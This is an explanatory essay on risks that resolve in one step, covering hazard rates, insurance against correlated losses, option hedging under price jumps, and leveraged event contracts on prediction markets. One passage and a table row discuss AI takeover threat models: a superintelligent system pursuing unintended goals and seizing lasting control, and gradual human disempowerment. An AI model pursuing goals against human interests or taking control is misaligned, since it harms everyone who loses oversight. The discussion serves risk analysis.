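# Risks that resolve all at once: why they are hard to hedge, price and correct in steps

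## What it means for a risk to resolve all at once

Insurers, engineers and investors usually describe a risk by the chance and size of a loss, but how the loss arrives also matters. A jump risk is one whose loss arrives in a single step, with no intermediate losses during which anyone could react, as when a house burns down in an afternoon. A gradual risk is one whose loss builds up in observable steps, each small compared with the total. For example, when the sea takes a few centimeters of beach a year, the people who live behind it can measure the loss, debate what to do and move. Many risks fall between the two, and the same risk can look like either one depending on who is watching and how often.

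The difference bears on four ordinary ways of managing risk. People hedge by holding a position that gains when another loses. They price risks so that someone will take them on for a fee. They compensate victims afterwards, through insurance or the courts. And they correct by trial and error, using small failures to prevent larger ones. Strategies for AI safety (the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm) often rely on versions of the last two. Developers release systems in steps, watch for problems while they are small, and expect to compensate people for the harm they fail to prevent. All four methods might fail against a sudden catastrophe, but it isn't obvious that suddenness would be the reason, because the catastrophes people have in mind are usually also enormous, unprecedented and permanent.

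### The hazard rate

For an event that has not happened yet, the basic quantity is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened so far. Let f(t) be the probability density of the event's date and F(t) the probability that the event has occurred by time t. Then the hazard rate, in the form that IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives, is

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

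The denominator is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It equals exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rate from time zero to t.

Suppose a house has a constant hazard rate of 0.001 fires a year. Over fifty years the cumulative hazard is 0.05, so the chance of no fire is exp(−0.05), or about 95.1%, and the chance of a fire is about 4.9%. After forty-nine years without a fire, the owner faces the same 1-in-1,000 chance in the fiftieth year as in the first. An owner who did not know the hazard rate would learn only a little from those years. They almost rule out a rate of 1 in 5, but barely help distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

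Hazard rates can also change. If the wiring in the house decays, the chance of a fire rises every year, but the loss still happens all at once. An inspector could detect the growing danger by testing the wiring, but an accountant who looks only at fire damage would see no losses until the fire.

### Five properties that suddenness travels with

A binary outcome has only two possible values: the event happens or it does not. Taleb (2019) points out in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that few real losses have this form, although people often treat sudden events as binary. An election has a binary result, but its economic effect can take any value. Earthquake damage and war casualties are also matters of degree. The distinction matters most for fat-tailed losses, where the chance of exceeding a size x falls off only as a power of x, roughly x^−α.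 Among losses beyond a high threshold K, the average is then α/(α−1) times K. With α at 2 the average is twice the threshold, and with α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one of his illustrations, it is more than seven times the threshold. A victim who knows only that a "collapse" has occurred therefore knows very little about how much money would cover the loss. A binary question can also be about a gradual process, such as whether a glacier will have vanished by 2050.

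The size of a loss is also a separate matter, and is best measured against the resources of whoever must bear it. Correlated losses strike many insured parties together, so pooling does not average them out. A novel risk has no record from which to estimate the hazard rate or the damage. When a loss is irreversible, no payment or repair restores what was there before.

Six cases show how loosely these properties hang together.

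| | Sudden? | Binary? | Very large? | Correlated? | Novel? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | Yes | No, damage varies | No | Hardly | No | Mostly not |
| Earthquake | Yes | No | For a region | Within a region | No, though one fault may stay quiet for centuries | Deaths are, most damage is not |
| Election | Yes, on the night | The result is, its effects are not | Varies | Yes, everyone gets the same result | No | Usually not |
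| Pandemic | In annual accounts, not in daily ones | No | Yes | Worldwide | The pathogen may be, the kind of event is not | Deaths are, most economic loss is not |
| Sea-level rise | No | No | Yes | Across coasts | Partly | For centuries |
| AI takeover | Yes, in the usual account | Nearly | Yes | Completely | Yes | Yes, in the usual account |

The house fire is sudden but has almost none of the other properties, while sea-level rise has most of them but isn't sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes a similar comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasted the "sudden and precipitous catastrophe" of nuclear war with climate change, a continuous process in which some damage is certain but the amount is not.

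Some cells in the table are arguable. Sea level rises slowly, but a family may experience it as a single flood, so a gradual risk for a coast can be a jump risk for a household. An election's risk resolves on a known date, which makes it easier to prepare for than an earthquake, and polls shift the odds for months beforehand. "AI takeover" here means that AI systems seize control from humanity and keep it. A partial takeover, or one that people reversed, would need a different row.

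### Ten thousand houses

A risk can be sudden and still be insurable, as house fires are. Suppose 10,000 houses each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a fire that costs $200,000, and the fires are independent. The expected loss is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. Here it is $200 per house, or $2 million for the group. An average of ten houses burn each year, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 houses, or $632,000. An insurer with $5 million on hand can pay for 25 fires, and would run short less than once in 50,000 years.

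If the houses instead face one event with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of destroying all 10,000 of them, the expected loss is still $2 million. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in the bad year it owes $2 billion. The standard deviation rises a hundredfold, to about $63 million. To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $2 billion of capital, a thousand times the expected loss. Only the correlation between losses has changed, since each house has the same hazard rate as before and each owner's loss is just as sudden.

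Even a small correlation between losses can make the total much more variable. If n houses each have a loss variance of σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of the total loss is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 10,000 houses and a correlation of only 0.01, the term in brackets is about 101, so the standard deviation is about ten times what it would be if the fires were independent. Adding more houses then does little to reduce the risk per house, because the part of the variance that comes from correlation grows roughly with the square of n.

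An insurer needs the $2 billion to be certain of paying its customers, but the law may require less. Insurers hold enough capital to keep their yearly chance of insolvency below a chosen level, which Kousky (2018) gives as 0.5% under the European Union's Solvency II rules. The event in the example has a yearly chance of 0.1%, so an insurer with no other exposure could pass a bare 0.5% test while holding no capital against it, and would then fail every customer if the event happened. The $2 billion therefore overstates what an insurer needs to stay in business. Insurers who do want that much capital can raise it from outside, for example through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

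Insurers often require a loss to be sudden. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner tells homeowners that their policies are "meant for sudden disasters". They usually cover a burst pipe but not a slow leak behind a wall, even if the owner had no way of knowing about it, because insurers regard the leak as a maintenance problem. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Five things your home policy won’t cover* also lists rotted boards and worn roofs among the exclusions. Warren, writing about the litigation over environmental damage, describes a standard clause in American liability policies from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s that excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". Insurers and their customers then spent years in court over contamination that had seeped out slowly.

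Texas home policies also exclude floods and earthquakes, which owners must insure separately. Both are at least as sudden as a leaking pipe, and both hit whole neighborhoods, so correlated losses are the more likely reason for the exclusion. The distinction is a matter of degree, though, because the same policies cover tornadoes and hail, which also damage many roofs at once.

### Who is watching, and how often

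Whether a loss counts as a jump depends partly on how often people measure it and how quickly they can respond. If an epidemic doubles every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in thirty days. An insurer that closes its books once a year sees a normal year followed by a very bad one. A health official who reads the daily count sees ten doublings and could in principle act after any of them. But if approving a response takes three weeks, the epidemic grows 128-fold in the meantime.

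Financial economists have measured the same effect in prices. In a common model, a price's movement is the sum of a steady drift, an accumulation of small random movements, and separate jumps. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) estimated the share of price variation that comes from jumps, using the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index, two stock indexes and three currency pairs. With prices sampled every five to fifteen minutes, jumps seemed to account for about 10% of the variation. With every trade or quote included, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the apparent jumps were bursts of very fast but continuous movement. The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American stock prices plunged and recovered within the hour, passes a formal statistical test for jumps on five-minute data, but the jumps are hard to find in trade-by-trade data.

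These jumps can still be real for some traders. Christensen and his co-authors point out that an options trader who checks the market every hour can experience a jump while an automated program trading tick by tick does not. A large fund may experience one even with perfect data, because it cannot sell its holdings fast enough. For practical purposes, a loss is a jump for any party that cannot see it and act before it is over.

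Whether a risk resolves all at once depends on information as well as speed, so the same bankruptcy can be gradual for a company's managers and a jump for its lenders. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) models a company whose managers watch its cash balance continuously. After a long spell in the red, the company defaults when its deficit reaches twice the size it had at the end of that spell, and the managers can see this coming. Investors know only that the company is in distress and for how long, so the default surprises them. For them, its hazard rate is one divided by twice the time since the distress began. The rate falls from 0.5 per year after one year of distress to 0.125 after four, presumably because the company's chances of recovery have improved.

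### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Writers on AI draw a similar distinction, mostly for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh names the two views the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing goals that people did not intend. She cites Ord as a clear proponent because he understands an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that add up to something terrible. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions make economies and political institutions less resilient until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

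The two paths differ in where the trouble starts (one system or many), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors), and whether it accelerates immediately or compounds over years. Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower path with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have each grown for years. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who have already lost trust in their institutions riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a global response.

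Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario also ends in a jump. As in the house with decaying wiring, the hazard rate climbs for a long time and then the loss comes quickly. Unlike the house, a society on this path suffers real losses along the way, but they are small compared with the collapse. The slow climb gives the society time to act, provided it can track the rising hazard. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is a reason to build monitoring, with separate bodies watching separate sectors and sharing what they find. She also grants that how to recognize early warning signals is still an open question, so the objection stands for now, at least in practice.

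*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a later survey of the field, uses "decisive" and "accumulative" as its headings for systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks by several characteristics, including intent and the number of agents involved. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents.

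*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a gradual path. Its argument requires neither a sudden advance in AI nor a plot by AI systems, so it does not depend on whether AI progress is continuous. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which protects human interests even where nobody intends it to. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in most of these roles, this protection disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

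The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities in a wealthy economy. Relative disempowerment is hard to notice early because growth and public services might look excellent throughout. To detect it, the paper proposes measures such as the AI share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law.

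Measuring people's gradual loss of influence would not be enough to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the money and the motive to influence policy. Rules that limit AI would reduce its economic value, so firms would look for ways around them, and a country that adopted such rules alone would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". If they are right, a loss can happen in small steps and still go uncorrected, because each step weakens the people who would have to correct it.

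Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument about incentives is one-sided, because both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and organize, resist and fight over it, so a gradual path may branch or reverse. That is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does discuss resistance, chiefly to explain why it would fail. The two sides mainly disagree about how strong the resistance would be, and neither offers much evidence that could settle it. Jedlička's other point, that expectations can themselves produce a sudden break, is more useful here. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by all withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the technology does, putting a jump in a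 supposedly smooth path.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a specific catastrophe is easier to imagine and discuss than harm that accumulates through daily use, so the latter may get less attention. If nobody records the steps by which a loss builds up, it looks gradual only in hindsight, and it may surprise the people it eventually reaches as much as the bankruptcy surprised the lenders.

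### The claim in four premises

The claim that the usual tools of risk management fail against a jump relies on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Dynamic hedging means keeping a hedge accurate by adjusting it repeatedly as prices move. It needs time between the movements. A jump allows none, so a party has only the protection it already held when the event began.
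2. To price a jump risk, a seller needs an estimate of the hazard rate and enough capital for the full loss. Years without a loss say little about the rate if the event is rare, and less if it is new. The capital is expensive when the loss is large and correlated.
3. Compensation works only if someone can still pay, someone can still collect, and money can make good at least part of the loss. Great size and irreversibility can break these conditions whether the loss comes in a minute or over a century.
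4. Correction by trial and error depends on precursors, meaning smaller failures or measurable signs that come before a large failure and share its cause. People must also recognize the precursors, and must still have the time and the power to act on them. Some jump risks may meet these conditions, and some gradual risks may not.

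## Hedging: why a position cannot be adjusted in the middle of a jump

Some hedges need no further attention once they are in place. A baker who fears a rise in the price of flour can sign a contract today that fixes next year's price. A dynamic hedge offsets only small price movements, so the trader has to keep adjusting it. But the trader can build this protection out of ordinary purchases and sales, even when nobody sells it directly.

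### The Black–Scholes argument

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The seller owes more as the share price rises, and can offset this by owning shares. The number of shares needed per option is the hedge ratio. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, derived it from the slope of the option's price against the share price. If the option gains 50 cents for each dollar the share gains, the seller needs half a share per option.

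"The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities" gives an example with a stock at $15 and an option at $5. A trader buys one share and sells two options, which leaves $5 of the trader's own money in the position. If the stock moves by a few cents, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. But if it jumps to $20 before the trader adjusts the position, the two options go from $10 to $15.75, and the trader's stake falls to $4.25. If the stock drops to $10, the two options fall to $5.75 and the stake is again $4.25. The trader loses 75 cents either way because the option's price follows a curve as the stock price changes, while the hedge follows a straight line.

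This loss grows roughly with the square of the price move. If the curve bends equally at every price, a $1 move costs about 3 cents, so a trader who readjusts after each dollar of a $5 climb loses about 15 cents instead of 75. The options also usually lose value as their expiry approaches, which benefits the trader who sold them. Black and Scholes showed that if the trader adjusts continuously and the stock price never jumps, the two effects add up to a guaranteed return. That return must equal the interest rate, or other traders would borrow money to exploit the difference. This condition determines the option's price without any estimate of how fast the stock will rise on average.

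### What a jump does to the hedge

Traders cannot adjust a position continuously, so their hedges have some error. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, points out that if the price moves continuously, this error shrinks toward zero as the trader adjusts more often. If the price can jump, part of the error remains however often the trader adjusts.

In Merton's model, the stock price makes small continuous movements, and every so often important news arrives and moves it at once. The news has a constant hazard rate, λ. When it comes, the price S changes to SY, where Y is a random multiplier. If F is the option's price and F_S is the hedge ratio, a seller who has hedged one option loses

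F(SY) − F(S) − F_S × (SY − S).

The seller's loss in a jump is the change in the option's value minus the hedge ratio times the price move. Suppose the stock in the earlier example jumps from $15 to $20. Each option gains $2.875 and the half-share held to hedge it gains $2.50, so the seller loses 37.5 cents per option, or 75 cents on the pair. Faster trading would not have reduced the loss, because the stock never traded between $15 and $20.

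The option's price curves upward, so a hedged seller loses from a jump in either direction. Merton describes the result as a steady small profit in quiet times and a large loss when news arrives. He adds that a better estimate of volatility would not have prevented the loss, since no finite figure in the Black–Scholes formula would have protected the seller. An option owner who hedges in the opposite direction loses a little most of the time and gains from the jumps.

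No other mix of stock and option removes the risk. A mix that cancels one size of jump will not cancel another, again because the option's price does not change in proportion to the stock's. Merton notes in a footnote that a riskless hedge does exist if the stock price moves only by jumps and every jump changes it by the same known percentage, since a trader can then hold the right position beforehand. Otherwise the hedge fails because the trader does not know the size of the jump in advance and cannot adjust the position during it.

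A market is incomplete if traders cannot reproduce every payoff by trading the available assets. One consequence, which Naik and Lee state in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, is that trading the underlying asset and a riskless bond is not enough to fix an option's price if the underlying asset can jump. A second risky asset may help. In *Lévy-Driven Option Pricing without a Riskless Asset*, Wang (2025) considers two stocks that jump at the same moments but by different amounts, so a suitable mix might cancel the jump. But the trader has to hold that mix before the jump, and Wang concludes that a perfect hedge is generally impossible unless one of the securities acts as insurance.

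Merton deals with the risk that a seller cannot hedge by assuming that each jump comes from news about a single company, such as an oil discovery or a lost lawsuit. A trader with hedged positions in many different stocks can then average the jumps out, much as an insurer does with independent house fires. The option's price becomes a weighted average of Black–Scholes prices, one for each number of jumps that might happen before expiry. If the only possible jump is to zero, the price is given by the ordinary Black–Scholes formula with the jump rate λ added to the interest rate.

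Naik and Lee study options on the whole stock market. A market jump hits every position at once, so sellers cannot reduce the risk by spreading it across many positions. The hedge fails for both single-stock and market-wide jumps. Whether sellers can tolerate the remaining risk depends on how correlated the jumps are across their positions.

### All-or-nothing payoffs near expiry

A hedge can also break down when the underlying price moves smoothly, if the payoff itself has a jump in it. An all-or-nothing option pays a fixed sum if the stock ends above the exercise price and nothing if it ends below. Its value follows from the second half of the Black–Scholes formula. For a payoff of $1 and an interest rate of zero, the value is N(d₂), where N is the cumulative normal distribution and

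d₂ = [ln(S/K) − v²τ/2] / (v√τ).

K is the exercise price, v is the stock's yearly volatility and τ is the time left in years. The hedge ratio is the slope of this value, n(d₂)/(Sv√τ), where n is the bell curve. If the stock is at the exercise price as expiry approaches, n(d₂) stays near 0.4 while the denominator shrinks toward zero, so the ratio grows without limit.

Take an option that pays $1,000 if a stock with 20% volatility ends above $100. The seller needs the following number of shares.

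| Time left | Stock at $100.00 | Stock at $100.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 20 |
| One trading day | 317 | 312 |
| One trading hour | 807 | 743 |
| One minute | 6,253 | 46 |

With a minute to go, the seller may need more than $600,000 of stock to hedge a promise to pay $1,000. The seller must sell almost all of that stock if the price rises by 20 cents, and buy it again if the price falls back. These trades still work in theory, but in practice each one costs money and moves the price, so the seller would do better to accept the risk of paying $1,000.

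### Event contracts

An event contract is a traded claim that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract trades at 60 cents, the buyer ordinarily puts up 60 cents and the seller 40. The exchange or its clearing house holds the dollar as collateral, to guarantee the payment, until it knows the outcome. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide to the American rules, calls this fully collateralized trading. The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States.

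Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, someone proposes an outcome and others have a limited time to challenge it. If they do, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that the result can differ from what actually happened. For example, the organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared two players winners, but the contract's rules allowed only one outcome to count as true. This is a form of basis risk, the chance that a contract's payout does not match the loss it was meant to cover.

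The price of an event contract resembles that of an all-or-nothing option, but the contract often has no underlying asset. A bet on whether an index will close above some level has one, but a bet on an election does not, because nobody can buy shares in the result. Merton stresses in a later paper, *Contingent claims pricing and the M-M theorem*, that the Black–Scholes formula uses the price of the underlying stock and needs no estimate of expected returns. A trader in election contracts has no such price. The asset that tracks the contract best is the contract itself, and selling it ends the position instead of hedging it.

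In *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2025) tries to supply the missing tools, mainly for market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell. The model describes a contract's price p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at a price of 0.50, about 2.2 at 0.90 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The log-odds move continuously in small amounts and jump when news arrives. Dalen requires that the price have no predictable drift after allowing for risk. This fixes the drift of the log-odds and leaves traders to hedge ordinary volatility, jumps, and the tendency of related events to move together.

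Dalen accepts that traders cannot reproduce a binary payoff by trading before the event resolves, so the market is incomplete. Dalen proposes a set of new contracts as a remedy. A variance contract's payout would rise with the movement in log-odds during a period. A corridor version would count only movements within a band, such as prices from 0.35 to 0.65. Correlation contracts would cover events that move together, like neighboring races on election night. A first-passage contract would pay a fixed sum if a price reached some level, say 0.70, before a given date, even if the price jumped past that level. All of these are insurance in Wang's sense. They transfer the jump risk to the seller, who still has to fund the payout.

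A trader could also hedge one event with another. For small movements, and if the log-odds of both events are equally volatile, Dalen's hedge ratio is

β = ρ × p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two. With ρ at 0.8 and both prices at 0.50, each contract on the first event needs 0.8 of a contract on the second. If the second price is 0.99, the ratio is about 20, and at 0.999 it is about 200. Dalen advises traders to scale the ratio down and cap it near 0 and 1, which avoids absurd trades but leaves part of the position unhedged.

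Dalen tested the model on 20 heavily traded Polymarket events, with noise added, by forecasting how much the log-odds would vary over the next 60 seconds. The model made smaller errors than models without jumps. This is useful to someone quoting prices through the day, but it doesn't test the final jump. When a contract resolves, its price becomes 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. A variance contract would have to stop before resolution or rely on an arbitrary cutoff, so it could cover the news before an event more easily than the event itself.

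### Hedging with borrowed money

Exchanges that lend to their customers also depend on being able to act between one price and the next. Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. Leverage here is the value of a position divided by the collateral behind it. If the market moves against a trader, the exchange closes the position while some collateral is left. In *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets*, Nechepurenko (2026) asks what happens when a perpetual future tracks the price of an event contract.

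In his example, a trader buys 1,000 units at 0.60 with fivefold leverage, so the position is worth 600 and the collateral is 120. If the price falls gradually to 0.50, the trader loses 100 and the exchange can close the position with 20 of the collateral left. If the price instead rises to 0.90, the trader gains 300 and the account holds 420 in equity, three and a half times the original collateral. If the event then fails to happen, the price drops from 0.90 to zero, the position loses 900, and the account ends at minus 480.

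The rise to 0.90 makes no difference to the final figure. If the price had stayed at 0.60 until the end, the trader would have lost 600 against collateral of 120, which is again minus 480. In general, someone who buys x units at price p₀ with leverage L ends with

E = −xp₀(1 − 1/L)

if the event does not happen. With twofold leverage the trader in the example ends at minus 300. With no leverage (L = 1) the trader ends at zero, having lost the 600 paid at the start. Any leverage above one leaves a debt. A seller faces the same problem if the event does happen, with 1 − p₀ in place of p₀.

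The identity assumes that the trader holds the position to the end, adds no collateral and has no outside guarantee. Nechepurenko uses these assumptions to identify what a workable design must add, which is a way for the trader to put in more money, reduce or close the position, convert it into fully paid claims, or find someone else to cover the loss. Setting collateral requirements from recent volatility provides none of these, and a contract that trades calmly at 0.90 for a week can still go to zero.

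### A week of Polymarket prices

Nechepurenko also tested several controls by replaying Polymarket prices from April 21 to 27, 2026. The controls raised collateral requirements and lowered the permitted leverage as resolution approached, changed the payments between buyers and sellers that keep the derivative's price in line with the event contract's, and halted trading in stages before resolution. Of 61,087 candidate markets, 13,298 had good enough data. Among those with usable prices in the last hour, the median price change over that hour was 0.50, half the possible range.

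He had set five targets in advance, and the controls missed three of them. The controls were supposed to cut forced closures by at least 30% at fivefold leverage, but closures rose by about 6% because the stricter rules closed positions whose prices later recovered. Losses to a hypothetical insurance fund fell by 5.1%, against a target of 50%. The share of accounts that ended in debt was supposed to fall by 75% but rose by 2.4%. At fivefold leverage, the share was 54.8% without the controls and 56.0% with the full set.

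The controls met two targets, but these results mean little. Forced closures in the final hour fell by 80.4%, but only because the halt stopped the trading in which they would have happened. In the last test, which used simulated traders, the median loss fell from 70 to 60 but the average loss rose from 122 to 144. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a later paper in the same research program, repeats the conclusion that a halt does not solve the problem of final jumps. It also warns against automatically demanding more collateral when an outcome is proposed or disputed, since a trader could make a proposal or start a dispute to trigger the demand.

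The replay covers a single week, and just over half of the markets were about sports. It also holds historical prices fixed, although traders would have behaved differently under different rules. Many of its hypothetical positions were far larger than typical trades. An account in debt does not always mean a loss for the exchange, because the trader may pay what they owe.

The change of 0.50 over the last hour could also consist of many small steps that a fast trader could follow, like most of the apparent jumps in the stock prices that Christensen and his co-authors studied. The last hour before a sports contract resolves may include much of the game, and the price moves with every goal. The replay shows that prices often move a long way near the end, but not how much of that movement comes in one step. The account identity holds either way because it is arithmetic.

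American regulators now have to decide whether to allow leverage in these markets. In March 2026, an affiliate of Kalshi, a large American exchange for event contracts, obtained a license to lend to traders, but it still needed the CFTC's approval for contracts without full collateral (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros*, 2026). In May, a group of senators wrote to the commission asking it to forbid such lending, particularly to retail customers (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). By September, Kalshi was asking for permission to offer it to a few large traders on some contracts, excluding sports, culture and bets on what people will say in public (Tupikova, *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, 2026). The remaining contracts include those on elections and commodity prices (Hoffman, *Kalshi to allow trading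 on borrowed funds*, 2026).

An election contract can fall to zero as abruptly as a sports contract, so excluding sports contracts does not remove the shortfall. Restricting the loans to large traders might do more, because they are more likely to have money outside the account. Nechepurenko lists this remedy, but it works only if the exchange can collect that money.

### Repaying the loan before the event

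Another remedy is to end the loan while the market is still open. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Axient*, designs a system that lets a trader buy real event contracts partly with a loan, then sells just enough of them before trading closes to repay it. In the earlier example, the trader would own 1,000 contracts and owe 480. At a price of 0.90, selling 534 contracts clears the debt, ignoring interest and fees, and leaves the trader with 466. If the event then does not happen, those contracts become worthless and the trader loses the original 120 but owes nothing.

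This depends on being able to sell in time. Nechepurenko proves that, without outside collateral, no such system can guarantee against a shortfall if the market may close early or buyers may disappear. Many traders may also need to sell at once, and they cannot all use the same buyers. Nechepurenko checks the rules on constructed cases, without market data, and discloses that he is developing the system himself. Even if the system works as intended, it avoids the jump by acting beforehand, like every other remedy on the list.

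### Paying in full, in advance

None of these problems affects a buyer who pays in full for a contract whose entire payout has already been set aside. Suppose an importer will lose $100,000 if a new tariff passes, and a contract that pays $1 if it passes trades at 10 cents. The importer buys 100,000 contracts for $10,000, and the sellers put up the other $90,000. If the tariff passes, the contracts pay $100,000 and cover the loss. If it doesn't, they pay nothing. The protection costs $10,000 either way, and because the importer never has to trade again, it doesn't matter whether the price climbs for a month or goes from 10 cents to $1 in a second.

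Leverage on either side can make this hedge fail. If the importer puts up only $2,000 and borrows the rest, a fall in the price from 0.10 to 0.08 uses up the collateral. The exchange closes the position, and if the tariff passes a week later, the importer has no hedge. If the sellers use fivefold leverage, they put up $18,000 instead of $90,000. When the tariff passes, the exchange holds only $28,000 of the $100,000 due to the importer, who depends on the sellers, or whoever guarantees them, to pay the other $72,000.

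Hedges that rely on adjustment or borrowed money therefore fail in a jump, but a fully funded claim can still work, within limits. The importer has to buy before the news, because once the price reaches 0.90 the same cover costs $90,000. The contract pays a fixed $100,000, while the tariff might cost the importer $40,000 or $300,000. Whether the price is fair depends on how well the market estimates the tariff's probability. The payout is also useful only if money still has value after the event, which is a safe assumption for a tariff.

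The sellers have to lock up $90,000 until the contract ends, in the hope of earning $10,000. The ratio is worse for a rarer event. At a price of 1 cent, they would set aside $99,000 to earn $1,000.

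## Pricing: what a premium for a rare event is made of

A seller who sets aside $99,000 to earn $1,000 breaks even on average if the event has a 1% chance of happening. Over a hundred such contracts, the seller would expect to gain $1,000 ninety-nine times and lose $99,000 once. Few people would take that risk for an average profit of zero, so the price has to be above 1 cent per dollar of payout.

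### Expected loss and risk load

An insurance premium has two main parts. The first covers the expected loss, which is what the seller pays out on average. The second, the risk load, compensates the seller for bearing uncertainty and tying up capital. The premium also covers expenses such as commissions.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within a year. The event has probability q and the contract costs p. The seller puts up 1 − p and expects to earn p − q. If the seller wants a return of r on that money, beyond any interest the collateral earns, then (p − q)/(1 − p) must equal r, which gives

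p = (q + r)/(1 + r).

With r at 3%, the prices are as follows.

| Chance of the event | Price of a $1 payout | Price divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5 cents | 1.03 |
| 10% | 12.6 cents | 1.26 |
| 1% | 3.9 cents | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 cents | 30 |

The last two prices differ by less than a cent, although one event is ten times as likely as the other. Most of each price compensates the seller for locking up money, and the amount locked up is nearly the same in both cases.

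Sellers can reduce the load by backing many independent promises with one pool of capital. The insurer of 10,000 houses in the earlier example needed $5 million when the fires were independent. At 3%, that capital costs $150,000 a year, or $15 per house on top of an expected loss of $200. When a single event could destroy every house, full cover required $2 billion of capital. That costs $60 million a year, so correlation alone raises the cost of capital from $15 to $6,000 per house.

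### Why a price is not a probability

The buyer also has a reason to pay more than the expected loss, because a dollar is worth more after a disaster than before it. Let m be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. Ignoring interest and the cost of capital, the price is then

p = qm / (qm + 1 − q).

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 3.9 cents when the event has a 2% chance and money would be worth twice as much afterwards. Economists call this price a risk-neutral probability. It behaves like a probability in calculations, but it reflects both the chance of the event and the value of money if the event happens. The Black–Scholes value of an all-or-nothing option, N(d₂), is also a price of this kind.

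Two markets that sell the same payoff should agree on its price, whatever the true probability. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, tested this with three Polymarket contracts from 2023, each paying $1 if Bitcoin was above a stated level at the end of a month. For each hour, Portnaya took the price of a Bitcoin call option traded on the crypto exchange Binance, with the same threshold and nearly the same end date. Portnaya then used the Black–Scholes formula to estimate volatility from that price, and used the volatility to value the $1 payoff.

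In the contract with the most data, on whether Bitcoin would end September above $27,000, the Polymarket price averaged 40.4 cents and the option-based value 34.8 cents. Across all three contracts and 287 hourly observations, the Polymarket price was 6.3 cents higher on average. The gap tended to halve in about four hours. It was about 4 points wider when the option-based probability was 10 points lower, and about 2 points wider for each extra day before expiry. Portnaya compares the wider gap at low probabilities to the racetrack, where bettors tend to overpay for horses that are unlikely to win. Slow movement of money between the two markets might also explain why the gap persisted.

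The pattern at low probabilities may be partly an artifact. Portnaya calculates the gap by subtracting the option-based value from the Polymarket price, so an error that makes the value too low also makes the gap too wide. The Black–Scholes step is also weak because it doesn't allow for the higher volatility that Bitcoin options with lower exercise prices tend to imply. Portnaya argues that allowing for this would widen the gap, but the usual correction narrows it by raising the value of the all-or-nothing payoff.

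The results also vary considerably. For one of the three contracts, Polymarket was cheaper in most hours. With options from another exchange, Deribit, the average gap on the same contracts was 11 points, while for four contracts on the cryptocurrency Ethereum the average was only 1.3 points. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust a low price as a forecast, but no reliable figure for correcting that price. Bitcoin is also a favorable case, because Polymarket's prices can be checked against a separate options market.

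### How a catastrophe bond works

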